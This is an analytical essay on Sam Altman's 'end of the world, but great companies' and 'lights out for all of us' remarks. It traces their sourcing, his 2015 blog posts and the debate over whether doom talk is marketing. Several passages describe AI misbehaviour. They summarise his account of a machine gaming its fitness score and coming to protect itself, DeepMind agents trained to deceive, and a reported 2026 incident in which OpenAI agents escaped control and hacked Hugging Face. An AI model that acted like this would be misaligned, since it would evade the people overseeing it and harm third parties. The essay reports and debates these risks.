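# Sam Altman's "end of the world, but great companies" and "lights out for all of us" remarks

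## What did Altman say, and in what setting?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. People often cite two of his remarks when they argue about whether AI is dangerous and whether its builders think it is. In June 2015 he told a technology conference that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world," and went on, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies." In January 2023 he told a venture-capital audience that the bad case for AI "is like lights out for all of us." Some critics consider the remarks salesmanship, though he may simply have been saying what he thought. Others think that someone who believed them should not have been building the technology.

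Altman held different jobs when he made the two remarks. According to the biography in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), he was president of Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. Y Combinator is a startup accelerator, a firm that buys small stakes in very young companies and coaches their founders. He made the 2015 remark some months before he co-founded OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit research lab, so he was speaking as an investor in other people's companies and had no AI product of his own. By January 2023 he was running OpenAI, and ChatGPT was about six weeks old. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*, wrote that the chatbot had drawn a million users within days and that Microsoft's new investment in the company was reportedly $10 billion.

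Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Fortune (2023) defined it similarly, as systems as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's purpose is to build it. Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills everyone. This could happen through misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, or through misuse, where people do harm with an AI system, deliberately or by accident. "AI safety" covers work against both dangers, and "alignment" is the part that tries to make systems pursue the intended aims.

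### The 2015 remark

Mike Curtis, who ran engineering at Airbnb, interviewed Altman on stage at OpenAir, a conference for software developers that Airbnb held in San Francisco. The earliest account is Weinberger's (2015) Business Insider report, *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*. It includes his own photograph of the two men on stage, so he was very probably there.

He wrote that Altman was speaking "today". The Indian edition of Business Insider stamped its copy 05:39 on 5 June, India time, which was 5:09 p.m. on 4 June in San Francisco. *Airbnb Opens Data, Machine Learning Code* (2015), a news item about the software that Airbnb released at the conference, also dates the event to Thursday 4 June.

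Weinberger led with Altman's opinion that cheap government money had inflated a "mega-bubble" across the whole American economy, and that worrying about the technology sector was beside the point by comparison. The end-of-the-world remark appears further down, in a list of quotations sorted by subject, under the growing market for AI. Weinberger gave neither Curtis's question nor what Altman said immediately before and after, so readers can't reconstruct the course of the conversation from the article.

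The list also records some of Altman's other remarks about AI. He said that if he were Barack Obama, then the president, he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to AI safety research and development, and that he had recently invested in a company doing "AI safety research". Two days later, Galef (2015) quoted these passages in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Galef was delighted. He noted that $100 billion was four orders of magnitude more than the institute's own research grant programme (so roughly $10 million), and joked about running advertisements for Altman as president.

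Altman also argued that people would rather live beside a coal plant than a nuclear one, even though the coal plant is more dangerous because of lung disease and similar harms. He said they react more strongly to "theatrical extreme risk", such as a meltdown, than to the "boring, slow, plodding" kind. He was defending nuclear power, in which Y Combinator had four or five investments at the time, and Weinberger's article doesn't connect the point to AI. But it shows that Altman recognized, in the same interview, that dramatic dangers draw attention away from dull ones, and still wanted to spend $100 billion on the danger from AI, one of the most dramatic.

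A longer version of the remark appeared nine years later, at the start of *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) about the economist Charles Jones. Stanford's business school first published the article on 29 May 2024. In this version, Altman says "I think that" AI will "probably, most likely, sort of" bring about the end of the world, and he describes the great companies as "created with serious machine learning". Machine learning is the technique of training a program on data instead of writing its rules by hand.

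Without a recording to check, my guess is that Weinberger tidied the sentence and that SIEPR's longer, later version is closer to what Altman said. Weinberger's version is much better sourced, since Weinberger seems to have been present and published it the same afternoon, while SIEPR gives no source. But the longer version reads like a transcription of speech. Reporters working from notes tend to trim "I think that" and "sort of", and hardly anyone adds such words. The phrase about serious machine learning would also be an odd thing to invent.

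Neither SIEPR nor TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world*, which reprinted the long version in June 2026, cites a recording. The choice between the versions matters little, because both contain the forecast, at least two hedges and the mention of companies. The longer one adds a third hedge and makes clear that the companies are AI companies.

The safety company that Altman had just funded was probably not OpenAI, although SIEPR's article says it was. Weinberger did not name the company, and Altman co-founded OpenAI only months later, as a nonprofit, which does not sell stakes.

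### The 2023 answer

Connie Loizos edits StrictlyVC, a newsletter about venture capital. She interviewed Altman for it in San Francisco on 12 January 2023, the date that Bove gives, and had also interviewed him for it three years earlier. The 2023 conversation also went out as a video and as a podcast, StrictlyVC's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on ChatGPT and Our Future with AI*.

Two transcripts of the interview are in circulation. *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* is the raw output of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, and contains errors such as "ChachiPT" for ChatGPT. *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* is a lightly edited automated transcript with the speakers labelled. They differ in filler words, but both include "lights out for all of us". Since both began as machine output, they could share a mishearing, but Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, whose reporting Bove drew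 on, also reports Altman using the phrase.

Loizos spent most of the session asking about business: why ChatGPT had surprised people, what Microsoft was getting, whether Google would catch up, and what schools should do. Altman called ChatGPT "a very weak and imperfect system" and argued for releasing such systems gradually, while the stakes were low, so that society had time to adjust. Loizos then took questions from the audience. One person asked when a fusion plant would sell electricity, and the next asked Altman for his best and worst cases for AI, and what he would and would not like to see.

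Altman spoke of everyone's doom in response to an audience member who asked him for the worst case. He could have answered with lost jobs or propaganda instead.

Altman described the best case first, in about 150 words. He said it was so good that he could hardly imagine it. He could sort of picture AI systems helping people discover more in a year than humanity had in 70,000 years, probes going out to the whole universe, or a world of abundance in which AI helped resolve deadlocks and everybody lived their best life. He added that anyone who starts talking about the good case sounds like "a really crazy person".

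Altman described the bad case in one sentence of about twenty words. He interrupted himself to say that he thought this was important to say, then called it "lights out for all of us". He did not explain how this would happen. The phrase most naturally means extinction, or something close to it, though he did not use the word "extinction".

Instead he said that in the short term he was more worried about "an accidental misuse case", in which someone gets hold of a very powerful system. He broke off mid-sentence to say that it was not as if the AI "wakes up and decides to be evil", and added that traditional AI safety thinkers reveal more about themselves than they mean to when they describe what AGI will be like. He said he could see the accidental misuse case clearly and that it was "super bad".

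Readers of the edited transcript objected to this passage in the comments. One complained that it caricatured misalignment. The complaint has some merit, because a system can pursue an unintended aim without malice. The same commenter agreed with Altman that misuse would cause more of the harm in the short term, but thought the two dangers were hard to separate. If a thief stole a model from OpenAI and ran it recklessly, OpenAI might well call that misuse, but misalignment would be what turned the theft into a catastrophe for humanity.

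Altman then said that it was "impossible to overstate the importance of AI safety and alignment work" and that he wanted to see much more of it. Quotations of the answer usually stop there or earlier. He went on to say that people talk as if work on AI capabilities and work on alignment were unrelated, and as if capabilities researchers were bad and alignment researchers good. He thought the two kinds of work were almost the same. He said that deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind ChatGPT, was going to solve these problems, and that progress in capabilities had so far helped to make systems safer. His answer thus became an argument for continuing to develop AI. He ended by saying that no soundbite answers work.

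Loizos next asked how far away AGI was. Altman said the question got harder to answer as AGI got closer, but he hoped for an early start and a slow "takeoff", in which AI would gradually surpass human abilities. Later, an audience member asked about safety in fields such as self-driving cars. Altman replied that ordinary safety engineering would carry over to those fields, though imperfectly, but that AGI needed its own methods because the stakes were so high and irreversible situations were so easy to imagine.

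### How the quotations travel

People often quote the 2015 remark without its second half. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* describes an undated version circulating online that leaves out the part about great companies. Its author, Amanda Caswell, restores both the year and the missing words and concludes that the line "wasn't a forecast". That conclusion goes too far, because the missing words change the tone considerably but don't retract the prediction.

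In June 2026 TechRadar made the remark its quote of the day. The headline uses Weinberger's wording, gives no date, and attributes the remark to "OpenAI CEO Sam Altman", though he did not hold that post when he said it. The setting and year appear only in the body of the article. Two months later the French news site Linternaute published a translation in *L'IA mènera probablement à la fin du monde* (2026), under a headline that calls him the creator of ChatGPT. The translation keeps only one of the three hedges in the longest English version, as "probablement". It also changes the tense, since "nous aurons eu de grandes entreprises" means "we will have had great companies", as if looking back on them from the end.

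Writers have quoted the 2023 answer more accurately than the older remark. Two weeks after the event, Bove quoted it as "I think the worst case is lights-out for all of us", replacing Altman's "bad case" with the questioner's "worst case" and dropping his aside that this was important to say. Shin (2023), who collected Altman's worries for Fortune that June, listed both remarks together and called the older one at least partly a jest. Capital Brief's opinion piece *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* also puts them side by side and gives the year of each. It quotes "lights out for all of us" from the 2023 answer but omits the best case Altman described first and the comments that followed on misuse and the need for safety work.

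## Did he mean it, and did he go on saying it?

Read literally, Altman's 2015 remark is a forecast that AI will more likely than not end the world, with no date attached. His 2023 answer contains no forecast. He was asked for a worst case and described one, which he could have done however likely he thought it was. The answer is therefore not evidence that he still held the view he had voiced in 2015. Bove obscured the difference between the two remarks by reporting that Altman considered the technology's future "a toss-up", which suggests even odds, although Altman gave no odds.

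### Was the 2015 remark a joke?

Writers who later quoted the remark disagree about how seriously Altman meant it. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, thought it "at least partially in jest". SIEPR's 2024 article took him to be serious. Caswell, in Tom's Guide, thought he was acknowledging the tension between the danger and the business opportunity. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*, similarly presented the remark as a dichotomy between existential risk and economic gain. Without a recording, nobody can settle the matter from Altman's tone or the audience's laughter.

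Although the "great companies" remark is structured like a joke, with a catastrophe followed by cheerful business news, Altman had argued seriously for something close to it a few months earlier. He did so at length in two posts on his blog, written before OpenAI existed. Jimenez (2023) reposted them as *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and ranked them among the clearest explanations of the danger by anyone at a company building AGI.

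In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman argued that people should fear what he called superhuman machine intelligence, and wrote that its development was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate, were more certain to happen, but doubted that they would kill everyone. He could not say when superhuman machines would arrive, but thought they very likely would at some point.

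He then explained how such a machine could kill people without hating them. It might be pursuing an unrelated goal and need resources that people were using. He compared this to washing our hands, which we do without any ill will towards the bacteria. Programmers often give a learning system a "fitness function", a score that the system tries to raise. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, Altman had found that programs often raise this score in ways nobody predicted. He also expected survival to be useful for many goals, so a machine might come to protect itself even if nobody had told it to.

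Altman also worried that progress driven by self-improving software might look slow for years and then go "vertical", though he admitted he couldn't tell whether superhuman machines were ten years away or a hundred. He wrote that it "may not be possible" for humanity to survive them. One of his favourite explanations for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, was that intelligent species always build machines that wipe them out and then hide.

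In the second post, Altman wanted the United States and every other country to regulate superhuman machine intelligence, and thought the US would need a new agency for it. Regulators would look for groups that were getting close to building it, and companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network and approve each round of self-improvement by hand. The first superhuman system would have to operate under a rule against harming humanity, though he conceded that nobody knew how to implement one. He was not very optimistic that the development safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors.

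The posts make it hard to believe that Altman was only joking about the danger. Whether he thought doom *likely* is a narrower question. The better evidence is a less famous passage in the second post, where he granted that superhuman machines could solve many of humanity's serious problems, "but in my opinion it is not the default case". That is close to saying the bad outcome is probable. The more often quoted sentence about the greatest threat is weaker evidence, because a threat can be greater than all the others and still be improbable. Altman also guessed in the second post that superhuman machine intelligence was decades away. On that timeline, "in the meantime" is fairly literal, since founders would have decades to build their great companies.

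In a 2016 New Yorker profile by Tad Friend, Altman said he prepared for disasters. He listed a synthetic virus first, then AI that attacks people, then nuclear war over scarce resources. He said he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in Big Sur that he could fly to. On his blog, he had also considered a virus more certain than hostile machines. The supplies are weak evidence about AI in particular, because gas masks would help more against a virus than against the machines he had described the year before.

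Altman most likely made a joke out of something he believed. "Probably most likely" may overstate the odds he would have given in a careful moment, but not by much if he meant what he wrote about the default case. Caswell's reading doesn't fit that passage, in which Altman gives his opinion about how things will turn out.

### How LessWrong took the 2023 answer

By January 2023 many AI safety researchers knew the blog posts, and the StrictlyVC answer puzzled some of them. They were most annoyed by Altman's line that safety thinkers "reveal a lot more about themselves" than they intend. They thought he was suggesting that people who expect an AI to behave badly are showing how they would behave in its place.

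In the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, one reader accused Altman of "inventing a guy to be mad at", and asked who actually thinks of models as people. Another disliked that he explained other people's views by their psychology, but would hold off-the-cuff remarks to a lower standard than writing. A third welcomed the interview as proof that he cared about safety and was willing to engage with it.

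The commenter who complained that Altman had caricatured misalignment gave the fullest reply. The commenter conceded that the remark had a little force, since people on the forum did say silly things, some of which came from analogies to humans, and even allowed about a 50% chance that worries about alignment were "totally overblown". But Altman worried this commenter more than the most confident pessimists did, because humanity could recover if the pessimists were wrong, but could permanently lose control if Altman was. The commenter also thought that a 3% risk of death within ten years would be much worse than the near-term misuse Altman had stressed.

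Someone else thought the image of an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil" worked by making an old scenario seem naive. A gradual transition sounds more grown-up than a sudden takeover, which sounds like a film plot, but that is no reason to think it more likely. This seems right, and Altman's own blog is further support for it. In 2015 he rejected the idea of an evil machine but concluded that an indifferent one could kill us all. In 2023 he rejected the evil machine again, then moved straight to misuse without mentioning indifference.

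Readers also criticized his claim that capabilities and alignment research are almost the same thing. One suspected motivated reasoning, since the claim is so convenient for a company that builds capable systems. Another argued that weak systems were never going to kill anyone, so making them smarter sooner cannot help, and that the safety that matters is that of systems capable enough to be dangerous. Altman had written in 2015 that the research needed for safeguards was "almost entirely separate" from the work then going into making AI useful. He may have had good reasons for changing his mind in eight years, but the only one he gave in the interview was that progress in capabilities had so far made systems safer.

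### From 2023 to 2026

Altman went on warning about AI through the first half of 2023. Shin quotes a February blog post in which Altman wrote that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world", as could an autocratic regime that got one first. On Lex Fridman's podcast that spring, he discussed the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, and granted some chance that there was no hope. He said the only remedy he knew was to keep releasing and correcting systems, so that fewer problems had to be solved perfectly on the first attempt. In May he told senators that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

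He also signed the statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published that May. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* gives its text, a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run two of OpenAI's main rivals, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it too. The statement uses the word "extinction", which Altman had avoided in January, but it doesn't give a probability, so someone who put the risk at 2% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 60%.

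In November 2023 he told an interviewer that he did not think we were all going to go extinct, and that he thought we were heading towards the best world ever. This is consistent with the statement he had signed, since a danger can deserve priority without being the expected outcome, but it contradicts the 2015 remark read literally and his earlier view that the good outcome was not the default.

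Extinction then mostly dropped out of his essays. In "The Intelligence Age", published in September 2024, he wrote that deep learning had worked and got predictably better with more computing power, and that superintelligence might arrive within "a few thousand days". The downside he discussed was disruption to jobs. In "The Gentle Singularity", from June 2025, he wrote that the takeoff had started. He still wanted the alignment problem solved before superintelligence became cheap and widespread, but the essay is mainly about abundance. In 2015 he had thought superhuman machines were probably decades away. The later essays are calmer, even though he now thought such machines might arrive within years.

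He was less calm in conversation. According to Platformer, on a podcast in 2025 he compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project and imagined scientists looking at their creation and asking "what have we done?" That July, he agreed with almost all the doubts the comedian Theo Von raised, but also offered a hopeful vision, according to Fortune (2025). In October he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. In 2023 he had similarly said he worried more about accidental misuse than about an evil machine.

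In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. In a blog post the same day, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, found the request unconvincing from a man who had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. He asked whether we shouldn't expect people to be alarmed if AI might really be the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman could reply that being alarmed is different from throwing firebombs, and the columnist agreed on that point. But Altman's request for calmer language is harder to reconcile with his calling the fear justified, unless he thought the language exaggerated the danger, and the quotations from his post don't show where he thought it did.

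He came closer to saying so on a podcast with David Senra in 2026. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes him complaining that many people building AI had been saying "there's a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world" and that they would race ahead anyway before the bad guys did. He thought this sounded really scary, and that the field had poorly explained AI's benefits and how to limit its harms.

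Altman did not dispute the 25%, but he complained about the impression it made. The complaint is awkward because his own best-known forecast was "probably most likely", which means more than 50%, at least twice the estimate he was criticizing. The figure also suggests that he was referring to Amodei. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives Amodei's estimate of the chance of doom as 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk's as 10% to 20%. Amodei had read drafts of the 2015 blog posts, and Altman singled him out in the acknowledgments.

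In July 2026 Altman in effect replied directly to his earlier remarks. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reported that he thought AI probably wouldn't kill us all, though he would not rule it out.

### Two interviews in September 2026

Altman sounded more worried by early September. During testing, a large group of OpenAI's agents had got out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI was about to release a more capable model called Astra. *Axios interview* (Allen, 2026) quotes him saying that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He expected that progress on alignment and safety would determine how fast OpenAI moved from then on. He did not want people to read too much into the Hugging Face attack alone, and called for caution because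 the models were improving so fast.

Even so, he told Allen, "I don't want to go too doomer here." He said things had gone better than people expected and that developers had better tools for the harder problems ahead. On stage with the US commerce secretary, he called OpenAI "the pragmatic centrists", who wanted to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism.

Axios published a second interview four days after the first, also by Allen, this time about startups. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* summarises it. Altman said this was the best time in the world to start a company, because Astra would give any founder "genius-level employees" in every field. He had once found it absurd when someone had a business idea and no ability to build it, but now he foresaw "the revenge of the idea guys". One of his examples was a person who had made software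 with an earlier model and sold it to 50 customers for about $500 a month each.

The Next Web rightly saw no contradiction between the interviews, since a technology can be dangerous and also make it cheap to start a business. Together, the interviews resemble Altman's 2015 remark in pairing great companies with danger, but in them he urges caution instead of predicting doom.

The warnings continued for another week. Altman told Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would stand up to OpenAI's investors if he had to pause or stop development. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a post in which he named two ways AI could go very badly: people could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power. He had written about the first danger in 2015 and passed over it quickly in the 2023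 answer.

### New evidence or new interests?

Altman has never withdrawn the claim that AI could end in disaster for everyone, but he has changed his mind about how likely that is. In early 2015 he thought the good outcome was not the default. By November 2023 he didn't expect extinction, and in July 2026 he still thought it improbable.

He has offered some evidence for the change. In the StrictlyVC interview he contrasted language models with earlier research at DeepMind, in which, as he described it, agents played games where they tried to deceive and kill each other. He thought that path "could have gone in a bad direction", whereas people can tell a language model in plain words what they want and which values to follow. He admitted that this had worked only a little so far. It is still a reasonable answer to his 2015 fear of programs that chase a numerical score without understanding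 what people meant by it. Anyone who had expected AGI to come from game-playing agents could sincerely have become more hopeful after seeing ChatGPT.

His other reason, that things have gone well so far, is weaker. In 2015 he had warned that progress could look slow and then suddenly speed up. If it does, a good record with weak systems is little evidence that strong ones will be safe. The LessWrong commenter who said that weak systems were never going to kill anyone made the same point. The Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI lost control of its own agents, is also evidence that things have not gone entirely well.

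His interests changed as well. In 2015 he had no AI company to protect, and by September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. But his warnings did not fade steadily as the company grew, as they should have if interests explained everything. He signed the extinction statement months after Microsoft's investment. In September 2026 he became gloomier, and told Shontell that the share sale was "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not happen before 2027. Self-interest alone can explain these episodes only if the warnings themselves help OpenAI, as those who accuse him of cynical marketing claim.

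Altman's essays of 2024 and 2025 dwell on abundance, and on Senra's podcast he objected to how frightening a number sounded without saying whether it was wrong. A chief executive who needs customers and public goodwill has reason to talk that way whatever he believes about extinction. How far his beliefs moved is harder to judge, because he has declined to give a number. If he went from thinking we would "probably" die to thinking we would "probably" survive, his estimate of the risk could have fallen from 90% to 10%, or from 55% to 45%.

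## Is the talk of doom a form of marketing?

Critics who call the warnings of doom hype often don't distinguish whether the warnings help OpenAI from whether Altman gives them for that reason. A sincere warning can still be good advertising. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, allows for this in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, and thinks such warnings are part of the sales pitch for AI, "intentional or not".

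Critics have suggested three ways the warnings might help AI companies. They could make AI look powerful to customers and investors, lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, or draw attention away from harm that AI is already causing.

### Fear as a selling point

Brian Merchant's Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* (March 2023) applied the advertising argument to Altman, who had just told ABC News that he was "a little bit scared" of what OpenAI was building. Merchant asked why a chief executive would keep telling the public how much his own product worried him, and concluded that it was good marketing. Such talk would frighten away most businesses' customers, but Merchant argued that OpenAI was selling power and that a frightening product sounds powerful.

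He expected this to attract two kinds of buyer. Ordinary users would be curious to try a program that might "unravel the world as we know it". Companies, which he thought would provide most of OpenAI's revenue, would sign up for fear of falling behind competitors. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s bought factory automation largely because they feared missing out, regardless of how useful the machines turned out to be.

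OpenAI has also published material that makes a model sound scarier than it was. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's training and failures, gives an alarming account that leaves out the people who prompted the model and intervened along the way. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and a scary one may be "the best advertising money can’t buy".

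Talk of doom might also impress investors. By October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering share sales that would value them at around a trillion dollars, and Serazio argues that only the most powerful technology in history could justify such prices. He also suggests, jokingly, that AI capable of wiping out civilization can surely handle some work emails.

The argument works better for some warnings than for others. Someone who warns that AI will replace office workers is advertising an ability that employers want, while someone who warns that AI may escape its makers' control is describing a defect, because businesses need software that follows instructions. "Lights out for all of us" is closer to the second kind. Altman also played down ChatGPT in the same interview, which doesn't fit with trying to make the product look powerful. He may have been selling OpenAI's future models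 to a room of venture capitalists, but his long, enthusiastic description of the best case would have served that purpose better than his one sentence on the worst case.

A few weeks after the column, Merchant told Hendrix (2023), in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, that he couldn't say whether Altman's strategy was fully conscious. He described a feedback loop in which an apocalyptic statement brings news coverage, which encourages the next statement. This is more plausible than a deliberate plot, and harder to refute, since a man could start with a real worry and then find that voicing it loudly was good for business.

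Hendrix also put the opposite case to Merchant. He said social media companies had taken two decades and many subpoenas to discuss the harm they caused, while OpenAI was volunteering the information, and he asked whether that isn't what we want from technology firms. Merchant gave OpenAI some credit for this, but asked why its most apocalyptic claims were coming just as it stood to make the most money. That premise is wrong for Altman personally, because he made his most apocalyptic claims in 2015.

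Critics have also treated Altman's cheerful statements as salesmanship. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complains that many of his statements sound like "hustles" or "pitches", and uses "The Gentle Singularity", his essay about abundance, as its main example. Both complaints could be right, since executives sell in more than one way. But if gloom counts as marketing because it makes AI sound powerful, and optimism because it makes AI sound good, nothing Altman could say about AI would be evidence against the charge.

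### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. AI critics worry that large companies will persuade governments that AI is too dangerous for just anyone to build, and that governments will then demand licences or safety tests that only rich companies can afford, shutting out startups. Open-source developers have a further problem because they can't recall a model after publishing it for anyone to download.

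Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman of this by name in October 2023. In a post quoted by Futurism, he wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and taught Altman at Stanford, made a similar accusation that month without singling him out. Ng said the biggest technology companies hoped to provoke strict regulation with the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct", Business Insider reported. He thought some of them would rather not compete with open source, and called the fear of extinction "a weapon for lobbyists", according to TechNewsWorld.

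LeCun also had a stake in the matter, since Meta was releasing its models openly. Having a stake doesn't make either him or Altman wrong.

The worry about regulatory capture has since become more pressing. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the companies with the most money and computing power were lobbying hardest for regulation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, which startups would find much harder. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) thinks that letting AI's builders decide how they are governed is a more immediate danger than the machines.

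None of this explains Altman's two famous remarks, at OpenAir and StrictlyVC, very well. Capture is a better objection to the lobbying of 2023 and 2026. When Altman called for a new regulator in 2015, he made his living from startups, which such rules would burden. In the 2023 answer he asked for more safety research and did not mention rules. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill with binding safety requirements. A company hoping to shut out its rivals might have welcomed the bill, unless it wanted only rules that it had helped to write.

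### Harm that AI is already doing

Alex Hanna, a researcher who studies the labour behind AI systems, and the linguist Emily Bender think talk of extinction misleads regulators. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, criticizes the 2023 extinction statement and Altman's Senate testimony that AI could go "quite wrong". They would rather regulators dealt with wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. In May 2026, Bender said the companies tell people to "look over here" and never mind the environmental destruction and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

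Hanna and Bender also argued that language models have no understanding and cannot reason, and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls. That argument looks weaker now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in November 2026. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the disarray among mathematicians. But their main complaint still holds, because a wrongful arrest is just as bad if the software is clever. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made the same complaint in 2023 without dismissing the long-term dangers. Techdirt quotes him calling them valid concerns that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" to divert attention from present harms.

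Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. AI companies, he argues, instead flood the debate with future risks. That would be an odd defence, though, because a company that wants to be left alone has little reason to announce that its next product might kill everyone.

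*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) names Altman among the executives who called for a slowdown that September, and argues that such talk is a convenient way to avoid known harms, whatever the executives believe. If so, the fact that it distracts from those harms is not evidence that they are insincere.

It is also unclear whether talk of extinction has distracted people from other worries about AI. It might crowd those worries out, or it might bring more scrutiny of AI companies in general. Lennard notes that the September warnings came amid mass opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms. She finds the timing suspicious, but it also suggests that people can worry about extinction and other problems at the same time.

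### The case for candour

Most of the people who profit most from AI don't predict doom, though we would expect them to if doom sold AI. In December 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Musk was the only current head of any of those nine who had explicitly said that AI threatened human existence. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical".

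There were partial exceptions. Google's Sundar Pichai said on 60 Minutes that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology, and Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the extinction statement. But Zuckerberg had also tried to quieten such talk. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he met Musk in 2014, with LeCun and other researchers present, to persuade him to tone down his warnings. He feared lawmakers would come to think companies like Facebook were going to harm the world.

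This is good evidence against a conspiracy of the whole technology industry but weaker evidence about Altman, because the companies have different commercial interests. Meta and Nvidia had large businesses that regulators could damage, whereas OpenAI in early 2023 was a small company with a new product. The executives remain divided, and each man's fears suit his business fairly well. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) found Huang and Zuckerberg warning about concentrated control, and Amodei about dangerous capabilities spreading too fast, while Altman wanted some openness along with an emergency brake for the most advanced models.

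Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers the same three motives and calls them all "clearly false". He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10% or higher. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn the public. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the next year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

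These people are evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear and that some insiders hold it at real personal sacrifice, but not that Altman shares it. Alexander's other main argument, that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies, comes closer to showing that he does. Alexander's detailed example is Amodei, who was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. The equivalent evidence for Altman is his pair of blog posts from early 2015.

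Altman's interests may have affected how often he raised the danger in 2015, but they don't explain well why he believed in it. He invested in startups, and by the time he spoke at OpenAir the plans for OpenAI were forming. Musk, already well known for his fear of AI, became one of its main backers. Altman's call for public spending on safety research might have suited him, since he was about to start a lab with a safety mission. But an investor with something to sell could have talked about great companies without mentioning the end of the world. A nonprofit was also an awkward way to make money, and the first blog post came out months before the conference.

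Around the end of 2023, an employee at one of the leading AI companies told a journalist that extinction fears there were "usually" genuine. The employee said they had discussed these fears privately with "basically everyone relevant". Karpf (2026), a hostile critic, likewise concedes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the people sounding the alarm from inside the labs believe what they say and aren't just marketing. He adds that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it.

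### Did Altman warn only while it helped?

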